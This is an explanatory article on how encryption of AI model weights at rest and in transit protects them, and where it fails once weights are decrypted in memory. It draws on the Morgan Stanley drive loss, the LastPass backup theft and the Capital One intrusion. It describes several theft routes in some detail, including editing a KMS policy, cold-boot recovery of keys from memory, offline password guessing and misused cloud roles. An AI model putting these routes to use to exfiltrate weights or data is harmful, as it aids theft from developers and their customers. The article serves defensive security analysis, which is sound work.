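# What encryption of stored and transmitted AI model weights still protects against once the weights are decrypted in memory

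## How model weights are encrypted and where they become readable

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights to produce its output, so nearly everything it can do depends on the weights. Companies that sell access to a model without publishing it have to keep the weights secret. They encrypt the weight files on their drives and encrypt them again when sending them over a network. But the machines that train or run the model ordinarily need the weights in readable form, and this encryption doesn't protect them once they are decrypted. Whether encryption prevents a theft depends on where the thief gets access to the weights and what else the thief has.

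Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments; a thousand make about 750 words), and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy.

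The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The running example here is a model with one trillion parameters, whose weights fill 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. A thief willing to accept some loss of quality could round each parameter to four bits (half a byte) and take only 0.5 TB.

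### Keys, and keys for keys

Encryption uses a key to turn plaintext into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes. Stored files are protected with symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with a key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Nobody can search through 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, so an attacker who has only the ciphertext learns little beyond the size of the file. In effect, the developer can keep 2 TB of weights secret by keeping the 32-byte key secret.

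Those 32 bytes then need somewhere to live. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the common answer, envelope encryption: one key encrypts the data, and a second key encrypts the first. Write *W* for the weights, *d* for the data key and *m* for the master key. The developer stores two things:

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}(d, W), \qquad e = \mathrm{Enc}(m, d)$$

Decryption reverses these steps. The master key *m* decrypts *e* to give *d*, and *d* decrypts *C* to give the weights. Since the wrapped key *e* is useless without *m*, it can be stored beside the encrypted file. The master key stays in a key management system (KMS), a service that stores keys and controls who may use them. In AWS's version, the master key never leaves certified hardware modules unencrypted. A developer can also change master keys by re-encrypting a few short data keys, without re-encrypting the 2 TB of weights.

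To decrypt the weights, a machine sends the wrapped key to the KMS, which checks the machine's permission and returns the data key in plaintext. The machine then decrypts the weights itself, so they never pass through the KMS. AWS does not store or track the data key after returning it, so the caller must manage it. The data key therefore stays in the machine's memory for a while, and revoking the machine's permission later does not remove a key it already has.

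With a KMS, reading the weights requires authorisation in the KMS policy rather than "knowing the key", according to a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Anyone with this authorisation, or decryption right, can obtain plaintext without accessing the master key, and anyone who can edit the policy can grant themselves the right. In the white paper's example, an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, makes a simple edit to the policy and decrypts the weights.

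### Three places to decrypt

A file in a data centre may have several layers of encryption at once, but where each layer is decrypted matters more than how many there are.

With drive-level encryption, the drive decrypts data before returning it to the storage software. Google encrypts its hard disks and solid-state drives with device-level keys that the device manages, according to Google Cloud's *Default encryption* (2024). The storage software reads back the same data it wrote, without handling this layer of encryption.

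The storage service removes server-side encryption one level up. This service includes the systems that hold and serve files, their administrators and their access controls. Google's storage systems split a file into chunks of up to several gigabytes, each with its own data key, so the example model would have 2,000 chunks at one gigabyte each. When a program requests the file, the storage system sends each wrapped key to Keystore, Google's internal KMS, which returns the data key. The storage system then decrypts the chunk and normally passes plaintext to the program. Amazon's S3 storage service has encrypted every new upload in this general manner since January 2023. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, a logged-in user with access permission notices no difference between encrypted and unencrypted files. A presigned link, which is a web address with the permission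 built in, also works the same way for both.

With client-side encryption, the owner encrypts the file before uploading it and decrypts it only on their own machines, after download. According to AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*, S3 "does not play a role in encrypting or decrypting" the file. An administrator of the storage service who copies the file therefore gets ciphertext.

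*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a client-side encryption scheme specifically for weights, which extends Safetensors, a popular file format for models. It encrypts each tensor (roughly, a matrix of weights) under its own data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The file's index stays readable so that existing software can locate the tensors. The paper assumes an attacker who has the entire file but none of the keys, which is the kind of attacker this encryption is suited to stopping. It does not cover how to protect the key service.

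### From the storage service to the accelerator

Suppose the developer is starting new servers for the trillion-parameter model. The model's checkpoint, the saved file of weights, is kept in a cloud storage service that uses server-side encryption.

The drives store only ciphertext and the wrapped data keys, while the master key is kept in the key management service (KMS). No one holds the plaintext at this stage, but the storage service is authorized to decrypt the weights for anyone with permission to read the file.

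A compute host, one of the servers that will run the model, now requests the file. The storage service checks the host's permission, has the KMS unwrap the data keys, and decrypts the chunks. The storage servers therefore hold both the plaintext and the data keys in memory before they send any data to the host.

A separate layer of encryption protects the weights as they cross the network, typically TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. The storage server and the compute host agree on a temporary session key, which the sender uses to encrypt and the receiver uses to decrypt. Both machines have the plaintext, while the cables, switches and routers between them carry ciphertext. This layer does not use the master key in the KMS.

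The weights are then loaded in plaintext into the compute host's main memory, where the loading program, the operating system and anyone who administers it can read them. They tend to stay there, which makes restarts faster. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that restarting Qwen3-8B, a model with a 16.38 GB file, took around 11 seconds because the operating system keeps recently read files in spare memory. When that memory was flushed first, starting the model from a network file system took 201 seconds. Operators who pay for idle accelerators therefore have good reason to keep weights in memory, and some design their software to do so. *ServerlessT2I* (2026) describes a system for image generators that keeps a model's first layers in accelerator memory and the rest in host memory until a request arrives.

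The weights then move from host memory to the accelerators, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. FlashServe, a loading system that the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) credits to Chen, stages the checkpoint in host memory and transfers it over PCIe, the internal connection between a server's main processor and its accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this transfer is unencrypted unless the accelerator has its own confidential-computing support. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, has 80 GB of memory, so the example model needs at least 25 of them. That takes four servers with eight each, and every server holds part of the plaintext weights. The four-bit version would fit on one server. No key is needed after loading, so the model can run for weeks without another call to the KMS.

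Client-side encryption changes only the early stages of this path. The storage servers handle only ciphertext, and TLS encrypts that ciphertext again in transit. The compute host then obtains the key and decrypts the weights, leaving them as exposed as they would be without client-side encryption. Zhu and colleagues' software decrypts each tensor when a program first uses it, then keeps the plaintext in memory so that later uses don't require decrypting it again. In their test, a tensor of about 300 MiB briefly occupied nearly 900 MiB because memory held the ciphertext and two plaintext copies, one produced by decryption and another made for the Python program that had requested the tensor.

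Decryption speed is not much of an obstacle. Loading the tensor took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds and copying data took most of the rest. At that decryption rate, one machine would decrypt the whole 2 TB in about six minutes.

### Why ordinary computation needs plaintext

An accelerator can't run a model directly on AES-encrypted weights, because the arithmetic depends on the weights' values and encryption scrambles them. Adding the ciphertexts of 0.5 and 0.25 and then decrypting the sum gives a meaningless value, not 0.75. Running a model takes billions of such additions and multiplications for every token. Training does them too, then adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

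Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, but it is still far too slow for frontier models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 25.3 seconds on eight H100s to process a 128-token prompt with an eight-billion-parameter model. Unencrypted, the same job takes 0.03 seconds on one H100, according to *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Much of this research also aims to protect the user's prompt rather than the weights. Both *Cerium* and Themis, a system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), encrypt the prompt and leave the weights on the server in plaintext.

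*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same gap in cloud computing generally. Operators typically encrypt data at rest and in transit, then decrypt it for processing. The draft's remedy is confidential computing, which runs the code in a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable to the host's operating system and administrators. The processor still computes on plaintext there, but fewer parties can access it.

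### Ciphertext and nothing else

Encryption prevents the theft of model weights only when the attacker obtains just the ciphertext and has neither the key nor permission to decrypt it. A stronger cipher doesn't help if the attacker can reach the plaintext at any point or have someone else's system decrypt the weights.

Suppose a thief steals a drive from a data centre's storage service. The drive holds ciphertext and perhaps some wrapped data keys, but the master key is in a KMS elsewhere, and the thief has no account authorised to use it. The thief can't read the weights unless a usable key was stolen along with the drive.

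An intruder who controls a machine that serves the model can copy the weights without a key, because they are already in memory in plaintext. Shutting down the key management service at that point would not protect the weights in memory. Even if the machine holds only a quarter of the model, it probably has permission to fetch the rest, and the storage service will decrypt those weights for the intruder just as it does for the machine.

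## Lost and stolen drives, and the Morgan Stanley case

A thief who takes an encrypted drive without its key gets only ciphertext. Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm, lost track of hundreds of drives, some of which held customers' details in plaintext. In September 2022 it agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting or denying the commission's findings (*In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC*, 2022).

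In 2016, Morgan Stanley decommissioned its two main data centres, in New York state and Ohio, and hired a moving company that had no experience of destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist company would wipe and resell the devices, and Morgan Stanley would get most of the proceeds. Early in the job, the movers dropped the specialist and began selling unwiped equipment to another company, which resold it, believing it had already been wiped. Morgan Stanley kept paying the movers' bills for wiping. The movers also sent it what they called certificates of destruction, which it didn't review. These certified only that the buyer had taken possession of the equipment.

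The movers handled about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but 53 storage arrays contained about 1,000 hard drives. In October 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and had access to its data. The firm bought them back. In 2021 it recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order, and the firm had notified about 15 million customers. It told reporters that it had "not detected any unauthorized access to, or misuse of" client information, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley hit with $35 million SEC fine over data security*. This is limited reassurance because the firm can't monitor the missing drives.

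The order does not specify whether the data-centre drives could encrypt data. Certain devices in the firm's branch offices could. They cached fragments of recently opened documents so that staff didn't have to wait for the data centre. Morgan Stanley didn't turn on their encryption until 2018, and because of a manufacturer's flaw it then covered only new or overwritten data, leaving older data in plaintext. The firm retired about 500 of these devices in 2019, and when it checked its records for them and for those retired earlier, it couldn't find 42 devices.

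With working encryption, the movers could still have sold the drives, but the consultant in Oklahoma would have received only ciphertext, provided the keys weren't sold with them. The movers left the drives in shelves that each contained a controller to manage them, and the next company sold the shelves with the drives still inside. If the controllers had stored the keys and unlocked the drives automatically, a buyer could have read everything by plugging in a shelf.

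### How much of a model is on one drive

A thief can do harm with even a few customer records, but a small piece of a model doesn't run. If a storage service spread the example model's 2,000 chunks evenly over 500 drives, each drive would hold four chunks, or 0.2% of the model. Someone who stole one drive would be far from having a working copy, even if the developer had encrypted nothing.

Losing a local drive from a compute host could be much worse. An operator may cache the weights there so that the server can restart without fetching them again, and a single large drive can hold all 2 TB. The four-bit version, at 0.5 TB, would fit on many laptops. Encrypting a drive that holds a complete copy could protect the whole model, so a developer needs to know which drives do.

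Splitting a model across drives also protects it less when the drives leave the building together. The controllers in Morgan Stanley's arrays striped data, or divided it among several drives, so anyone trying to read it needed most of those drives in the right order. The firm's policy advised against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure, but the movers took whole shelves. A developer who retired whole racks of storage in the same way could hand over most of a model at once.

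### When encryption protects a lost drive

Encryption protects the data on a lost drive if the key is somewhere else, the encryption is sound, and it covers everything written to the drive. Morgan Stanley's branch devices did not meet the last condition. A model checkpoint would be left unencrypted in the same way if an engineer copied it to a server before turning on encryption that applied only to new files.

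Soundness is harder for a customer to check. *Self-encrypting deception*, by the Dutch researchers Meijer and van Gastel, reports on nine solid-state drives that encrypt their own contents. The drives came from Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk, which together made roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. The researchers reverse-engineered the drives' firmware, or built-in software, to find out what an attacker could read from a switched-off drive without the password. They published their first findings in November 2018 and added a Sandisk drive later.

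They rated Crucial's MX100, MX200 and MX300 and Samsung's portable T3 and T5 as compromised, and Sandisk's X600 as probably compromised. The result for Samsung's 840 EVO and 850 EVO depended on the settings. They rated only the Samsung 950 PRO as probably safe.

The drives were vulnerable because they stored everything needed to decrypt their data. In a sound design, the drive needs the password to compute its data key. The T3 used the password only for a check in its firmware, and the researchers unlocked the drive by altering that check through a debugging port so that it accepted any password. The MX300 did compute its keys from the password, but it also stored a copy of the key that unlocked all the others, encrypted under a password of zeros. The flaws also exposed people who used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, because by default it left encryption to any drive that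 supported it.

These findings are now dated for the drives concerned. According to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, Crucial released patched firmware and Samsung updated its portable drives, but Samsung advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption instead. The drive maker Seagate told the vulnerability-reporting centre CERT/CC that its self-encrypting drives already had certified protections against these attacks. Microsoft changed BitLocker's default so that it no longer relied on the drive's own encryption. *Announcing hardware-accelerated BitLocker* (Sosnowski, 2025) describes moving the encryption into a dedicated part of the processor chip, starting with new Intel PCs.

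The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has published a specification called L.O.C.K. for self-encrypting data-centre drives. Under the design from OCP (2025), a separate block of hardware and software handles the data keys and the drive's own firmware has no access to them, so a bug like the MX300's couldn't expose them. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their storage products. Another approach is to avoid storing the keys on the drive. Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* describes drives that receive their keys from outside and lose them when the power goes off.

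### A drive, a switched-off server and a running server

A thief who steals a whole server, rather than just its drive, may also get the means of unlocking the drive. Operators want servers to restart after a power cut without someone typing in a password. A trusted platform module, a chip on the motherboard that protects the disk key and helps to unlock the disk at start-up, can make this possible. BitLocker's default mode in 2008 relied on this chip alone. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Lest We Remember* that a thief could therefore steal a computer that had been off for weeks and switch it on, and it would load its disk keys into memory before the login screen appeared. The thief then only had to extract the keys from memory.

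A switched-off server is safer if it fetches its key from a KMS. Once it leaves the data centre, it should no longer reach the KMS, and the developer can revoke its permission as soon as anyone notices the theft. This protection fails if the KMS accepts requests from anywhere and the server's drive holds the login details in plaintext. The thief could then start the server, or copy the login details, and request the key before the permission is revoked.

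A running server already has the weights in memory, and often the disk key too. Cutting the power doesn't erase this data immediately. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, which leaks and needs constant refreshing. Halderman and colleagues filled the memory of several computers with a known pattern, cut the power and measured how much survived. At normal operating temperatures, the machine whose data faded fastest lost all of it in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C with spray from upturned cans of air duster, typically fewer than 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. One module lost 0.17% of its bits after an hour in liquid nitrogen.

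That was long enough to restart a machine with a small program that copied its memory, or to move the memory modules to another computer. The researchers recovered disk keys from five encryption products, including BitLocker, Apple's FileVault and the open-source TrueCrypt. Their automated attack on a BitLocker laptop with 2 GB of memory took about 25 minutes.

To save time, AES software expands a key into a longer table called a key schedule, which takes up 240 bytes for a 256-bit key. A fixed rule determines each entry from earlier ones, so a program can find keys by scanning memory for any block that nearly fits the rule. The same redundancy let the researchers reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key within seconds, even with 10% of the bits decayed.

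For a thief using this method, the key is probably a better target than the weights in memory. Two terabytes of weights have no rule like the key's for correcting errors, and one wrong bit in a number's exponent can change its value enormously. A server's accelerators may also hold only a quarter of the model, but if its local drive holds a complete encrypted copy, the recovered key decrypts all of it without errors.

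### Cold-boot attacks on current memory

Newer memory usually loses data faster once the power is cut. 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) covers twelve modules of DDR4 and DDR5, the two latest generations of standard memory. Most had too little useful data left to recover after about three seconds without power, and the three desktop DDR5 modules lost everything immediately. One 4 GB DDR4 module kept some data for up to two minutes, though a larger one from the same product family lost its contents almost immediately. 3mdeb, a firmware company, ran each series only once and only at room temperature.

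Cooling can make memory keep its data much longer after it loses power. In *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017) chilled a DDR4 module to −25 °C, moved it to another machine and recovered disk-encryption keys, even though the processor had scrambled the data in memory by combining it with pseudo-random patterns. The room-temperature results for DDR5 therefore don't rule out the same attack on chilled DDR5 modules.

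Most servers use error-correcting memory, which the firmware overwrites at start-up. This overwriting prevented the testers from measuring how the memory's contents decayed, according to 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025). It would also stop a thief from recovering data by just restarting the server. But Halderman and colleagues noted that an attacker could move the memory modules to a machine that doesn't overwrite them.

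None of these experiments covered accelerator memory, where the weights are held most of the time. On an H100, this memory shares a package with the processor, so a thief can't unplug it like an ordinary module. Thieves may still be able to read fixed chips, though. *Ice Ice Baby* (Cui, 2023) presented a low-cost robot that extracts the contents of older memory chips soldered to a circuit board.

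A better defence is to encrypt main memory with a key that stays inside the processor. Some processors already support this, and 3mdeb had to disable it on its DDR5 desktop machine to run the tests. When it is on, someone who removes the memory modules gets ciphertext. But the running machine still decrypts its memory for its own software, and physical attacks on confidential computing are also a problem.

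A thief who can keep the power on doesn't need to freeze the memory. Meijer and van Gastel mention hot-plugging, in which an attacker connects an unlocked drive to another computer without interrupting its power. Carrying off an eight-accelerator server while it's running would be difficult, so hot-plugging is more of a risk from someone who can work on the server inside the data centre.

### Erasure by destroying the key

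Encryption also gives the owner a quick way to erase a drive. The developer stores the encrypted weights *C* and the wrapped data key *e*. Destroying every copy of the data key *d*, including *e*, makes *C* permanently unreadable. So does destroying every copy of the master key *m*, because nobody can then unwrap *e*. Destroying a key takes moments, while overwriting 2 TB could take hours. If Morgan Stanley had encrypted its arrays, it could have erased them this way before the movers arrived.

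It is hard to be sure that no copy of the key remains. Solid-state drives spread out wear by writing new versions of data to different places, so an old version can survive for a while. On the Samsung 840 EVO, Meijer and van Gastel found that about one in 20 updates to the key records left the previous version behind, typically for up to a week of office use. If that version dated from before the owner set a password, it contained the data key unprotected. Similarly, a forgotten backup of the KMS could preserve a key that a developer meant to destroy.

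Cloud providers have responded by physically destroying drives by default, according to OCP, because they don't generally trust the drives' built-in erasure functions. The specification cites Meijer and van Gastel's study in support. L.O.C.K. is meant to make reuse safe enough to end this waste. Every data key on the drive depends on a secret seed held in fuses, so destroying the seed makes all the keys unrecoverable. The drive can then report that it is in an erased state.

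US government guidance now covers the method in more detail too. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced NIST's 2014 edition. The changes listed by NIST (2025) include advice on destroying keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the drive. Such keys let a developer with a KMS erase thousands of chunks by destroying one master key, but this doesn't erase a plaintext copy that a compute host has already cached on its own drive.

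## Stolen backups, and the LastPass case

The theft of a backup is harder to notice than the theft of a drive because the thief can copy the data and leave the original in place. The owner may not find out for months. In 2022 a thief copied backups from LastPass, a widely used password manager. Some of the data was unencrypted, and investigators believe that thieves have since decrypted some of the rest by guessing passwords.

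LastPass stores each customer's passwords and notes in a "vault". The customer's device encrypts these with a key computed from a master password, which LastPass never receives. LastPass ran its service from its own data centres and sent backups of its database, including the vaults, to Amazon's S3 storage service. The backups had a second layer of encryption there, under a key LastPass supplied (the "backup key" below).

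### How the thief reached the backups

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined LastPass's British company £1.2 million, and the regulator's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes the theft in detail. Downloading the backups required an access key for the Amazon account and the backup key. LastPass kept the backup key encrypted in a source-code repository, so a thief also needed a third key to decrypt it. Four senior employees had that third key in their work vaults.

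In August 2022 an intruder took over a software developer's laptop and copied 14 of LastPass's roughly 200 code repositories, which included the encrypted backup key. LastPass believed this key was still safe because its decryption key was stored elsewhere. The company replaced the plaintext credentials in the stolen code and, between 16 and 18 August, the Amazon access keys.

Meanwhile, on 12 August, an intruder had broken into the home computer of one of the four employees through a known flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program. The intruder used malware to record the engineer's master password as it was typed, and a stolen browser cookie to get past the second login check. The engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work one, so the same password opened both. The work vault contained the Amazon access key and the key that decrypted the backup key. The intruder exported the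 vault's contents on 20 August, after LastPass replaced the access keys, so the export presumably included the new ones. The ICO could not confirm that the same people carried out both intrusions.

Amazon's logs show the thief copying data between 19 August and 22 September. The privacy regulator in Alberta, Canada, quotes a LastPass notice that dates the copying of five database backups to the last two weeks of that period (Alberta OIPC, 2023). Amazon's monitoring raised an alert in mid-October, but LastPass's security team didn't hear of it until 2 November because of confusion over who should investigate it.

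LastPass had stored the three keys in separate places, as good practice recommends. But one engineer's vault held two of them, and the thief had already taken the third from the code repositories. Separating keys helps only if taking over one person's account doesn't give a thief all the keys they still need.

### What the thief could read

With the backup key, the thief could read everything that had only the outer layer of encryption: names, billing addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses customers had connected from. The email addresses included those of 1.6 million people in the UK. Encryption did not protect this data because the thief had both the ciphertext and its key.

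The vaults had their own encryption underneath. In *Notice of Security Incident*, LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2022), told customers that usernames, passwords and notes were still encrypted but website addresses were not. Palant (2022), in *What data does LastPass encrypt*, had found that LastPass merely wrote the addresses in hexadecimal, which anyone can convert back. A thief could use them to find vaults belonging to customers of cryptocurrency exchanges and attack those first. Similarly, a thief who steals a folder of encrypted checkpoints can still see the file sizes and usually the file names, which may be enough to pick out the most valuable model.

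The thief also took encrypted backups from GoTo, LastPass's sister company, but had the key to only some of them, according to IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked*. Without a key, the thief had only ciphertext for the rest, which is what encryption is meant to ensure.

Staff at some business customers logged in through their employer's own system, and LastPass encrypted their vaults under a hidden master password made by combining random strings stored in different places. Toubba told these customers in December 2022 that the thief had none of the strings, but Palant (2023), in *LastPass breach update*, reported that half of the hidden password was in a stolen backup whose decryption key the thief also had. The thief still needed the other half, which was random and couldn't be worked out from the first.

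### Guessing a password offline

Most customers' vaults depended on a master password that someone had made up. To test a guess, the thief runs it through the same calculation as the customer's device, tries the resulting key on the stolen vault and checks whether readable text comes out. LastPass's servers play no part in this, so they can't lock the account after ten wrong guesses, ask for a second login check or record the attempts. The thief can add more computers or, because the stolen copy never expires, wait for faster ones.

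If a secret is equally likely to be any of 2<sup>*b*</sup> values and the thief tests *r* guesses per second, trying them all takes

$$T = \frac{2^b}{r} \text{ seconds}$$

and on average the thief succeeds halfway through. The table assumes one million guesses per second. This is only a rough figure. Experts cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, speak of "millions" per second on powerful systems, and the real rate depends on the equipment and the account's settings.

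| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two words from a list of 10,000, then two digits | 10<sup>10</sup> (33 bits) | 2.8 hours |
| 40-bit password | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 13 days |
| Twelve random letters and digits | 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> (71 bits) | 100 million years |
| Random 256-bit key | 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>63</sup> years |

A 40-bit password is about as strong as eight random lowercase letters and digits, and most people choose something easier to guess. Toubba said that guessing a master password would take "millions of years" for customers who used the default settings, which required at least twelve characters. That is about right for twelve random characters, but a password made of two five-letter words and two digits is just as long and could be guessed in less than three hours at the assumed rate.

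LastPass slowed guessing by making devices run each password through many rounds of a scrambling function to get the key, with a default of 100,100. If the thief can make a million guesses per second at that setting, they could make a hundred million per second against an account with a hundredth as many rounds, and the 40-bit password would last about three hours. LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000 rounds, which would stretch the 13 days to about 76. The increase doesn't protect the stolen copies, which keep the settings they had in 2022.

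No plausible improvement in hardware threatens the random key, since a machine a trillion times faster would still need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to find it. Mathematical advances in code-breaking would mainly threaten the public-key methods used on network links.

Key management systems generate random keys, so a thief who steals a properly encrypted checkpoint can't guess the key. But if a researcher puts a copy of the weights in a password-protected archive, or stores the random key in a file that a password unlocks, the thief can try to guess the password instead. The LastPass intruder used an even simpler method to get the backup key, watching an engineer type the password that led to it.

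### Evidence that thieves opened the vaults

In August 2023, Taylor Monahan of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, who had been documenting a series of thefts, concluded that nearly every victim had stored a "seed phrase" in LastPass (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). Anyone with a wallet's seed phrase can spend the money in it. Monahan and another researcher, Nick Bax, worked with dozens of people who had lost six-figure sums. They found none of the hacked email or phone accounts that usually come before such thefts. Many of the victims had simple master passwords and were among LastPass's oldest customers, whose accounts were more likely to use far fewer rounds of password hashing. One victim, interviewed for another KrebsOnSecurity (2023) article, lost more than $3 million. He had joined LastPass nearly a decade earlier and never changed his eight-character master password.

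US investigators came to the same conclusion about a much larger theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025) describes the theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency in January 2024. A colleague of the victim had saved the wallets' private keys in an online password manager (unnamed in the complaint) that was breached in August and November 2022. Agents found no sign of intrusion on the colleague's devices, and the FBI had told them of similar cases, so the agents inferred that the thieves had got the keys from the stolen vault data.

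This is an inference by elimination, and the colleague's description of the vault's password as long and unique counts against it. A long random password would have been impractical to guess, so either this one was easier to guess than that description suggests, or the keys leaked in some other way.

LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity in March 2025 that law enforcement had not made it aware of any conclusive evidence linking the thefts to its breach. The ICO wrote in November 2025 that it had seen no evidence of anyone accessing vault data in unencrypted form, though its case was about how LastPass had let the data be stolen. In December, LastPass agreed to pay at least $8.2 million to settle a lawsuit, plus up to $16.25 million to reimburse cryptocurrency losses, but denied wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025).

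Thieves may still be cracking the stolen vaults years after the breach. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, by TRM Labs, covers more than $35 million in stolen funds, including about $7 million from a wave of thefts that the company identified in September 2025. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, assumes that these thefts came from LastPass vaults, so its work is better evidence of how long the thefts continued than of how they happened.

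Thieves probably cracked some of the vaults. Nearly all the victims had kept seed phrases in LastPass, which is unlikely to be chance, although any large group of cryptocurrency owners would include a few LastPass users. The evidence is still circumstantial, because none of these sources reports a recovered master password or a record of the guessing. The number of vaults opened is unknown.

### Counting the copies of a model

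A developer has to protect more than the finished model. Training software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. The last few checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the final model, and a thief needs only one good copy. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model keeps 20 checkpoints and stores each in three places, that makes 60 copies, or 120 TB of weights, not counting the copies researchers make to fine-tune, compress or test.

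Some copies stay encrypted automatically. If the backup software copies ciphertext, the replica is ciphertext under the same key. But a researcher who loads a checkpoint, rounds its weights to four bits and saves the result has written a new file from plaintext. Whether that 0.5 TB file is encrypted, and under whose key, depends on where the researcher saved it, and nobody will check unless the file is in the developer's records.

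The keys need the same attention. A single master key for all 60 copies is convenient, but anyone who gains the right to use it can decrypt whichever copy is easiest to steal. Separate keys for separate projects limit the damage, as they may have done for GoTo. Backups are especially hard to protect because the developer has to be able to restore them after losing its main systems, which makes it tempting to keep the keys, or a login that leads to them, close to the backup. A thief who finds both can decrypt the weights on their own hardware without accessing a server that runs the model.

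The size of the files protects them less than it might seem to. In the LastPass case, 34 days passed between the first and last recorded copying. A thief with that much time could copy all 2 TB at 0.7 MB per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

### Changing keys after a theft

A developer that discovers a theft will want to rotate its keys, which means replacing them with new ones, and revoke the thief's permission to use the KMS. These steps can stop further thefts, but they don't reach a file the thief already has. Rotating the master key from *m* to *m′* leaves the encrypted weights *C* as they were and replaces only the wrapped data key *e*:

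$$e' = \mathrm{Enc}(m', d)$$

The data key *d* has not changed, so a thief who has *C* and *d* can still compute the weights, *W* = Dec(*d*, *C*), without contacting the KMS.

Revocation can work if the thief has copied *C* and *e* and stolen a login for the KMS, but hasn't yet used the login to unwrap the data key *d*. Cancelling the login then leaves the thief with ciphertext they can't decrypt. Rotating the master key without cancelling the login may not be enough, because a KMS commonly keeps old versions of a master key so that existing files stay readable. The developer should be able to tell from the KMS's logs whether anyone used the login to unwrap *d* before it was cancelled.

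If a thief may have the data key but hasn't yet copied the weights, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and delete the old ciphertext everywhere, including in backups. LastPass could have taken a similar step in August 2022. If it had replaced the backup key along with the access keys and re-encrypted its backups, the copy of the old key in the stolen code would probably have been useless. LastPass didn't see the need because the thief had only an encrypted copy of the key, but on 20 August the thief exported the means to decrypt it.

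LastPass's customers could also change the passwords in their vaults and move their cryptocurrency to wallets with new seed phrases. A thief who later cracked a vault would then find only old passwords and the seed phrases of emptied wallets. A developer can't make stolen weights useless in this way. Training a better model makes the stolen one less valuable, but the stolen copy will still run as well as it did on the day of the theft.

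## Attackers inside the storage service, and the Capital One case

The LastPass thief needed both a login for the storage account and a separate decryption key. With server-side encryption, the login is often enough, because the storage service decrypts files for any request it accepts. In March 2019, an intruder used a stolen login to copy the details of about 106 million people from the US bank Capital One, which routinely encrypted its data.

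### How the intruder got in

Paige Thompson had worked as a systems engineer on Amazon's S3, but she broke in from outside, more than two years after leaving the company. She scanned millions of internet addresses belonging to AWS customers for weak spots, according to the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling on her sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson*. At Capital One she found a misconfigured firewall that let outside commands run on a server.

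*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019) describes three commands that Capital One found in a file posted under Thompson's name on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first obtained credentials for a role, which is an identity with its own permissions that a server or program can take on. The role's name ended in "WAF-Role", and WAF usually stands for web application firewall, a filter for web traffic. The second command used the role to list more than 700 of the bank's buckets, the top-level folders in S3. The third copied files from every bucket the role was allowed to read. Capital One ran the commands and confirmed that they worked.

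None of the three commands broke any encryption. Thompson's requests carried genuine credentials, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes them as passing for legitimate commands from someone with permission to send them. They did look unusual in the logs, because the role didn't normally list buckets and some requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The role had opened one of the stolen files only once in more than six months, on the day Thompson copied it, so its permission to read that file was probably unnecessary. Capital One learned of the theft only from a stranger's email on 17 July, almost four months later.

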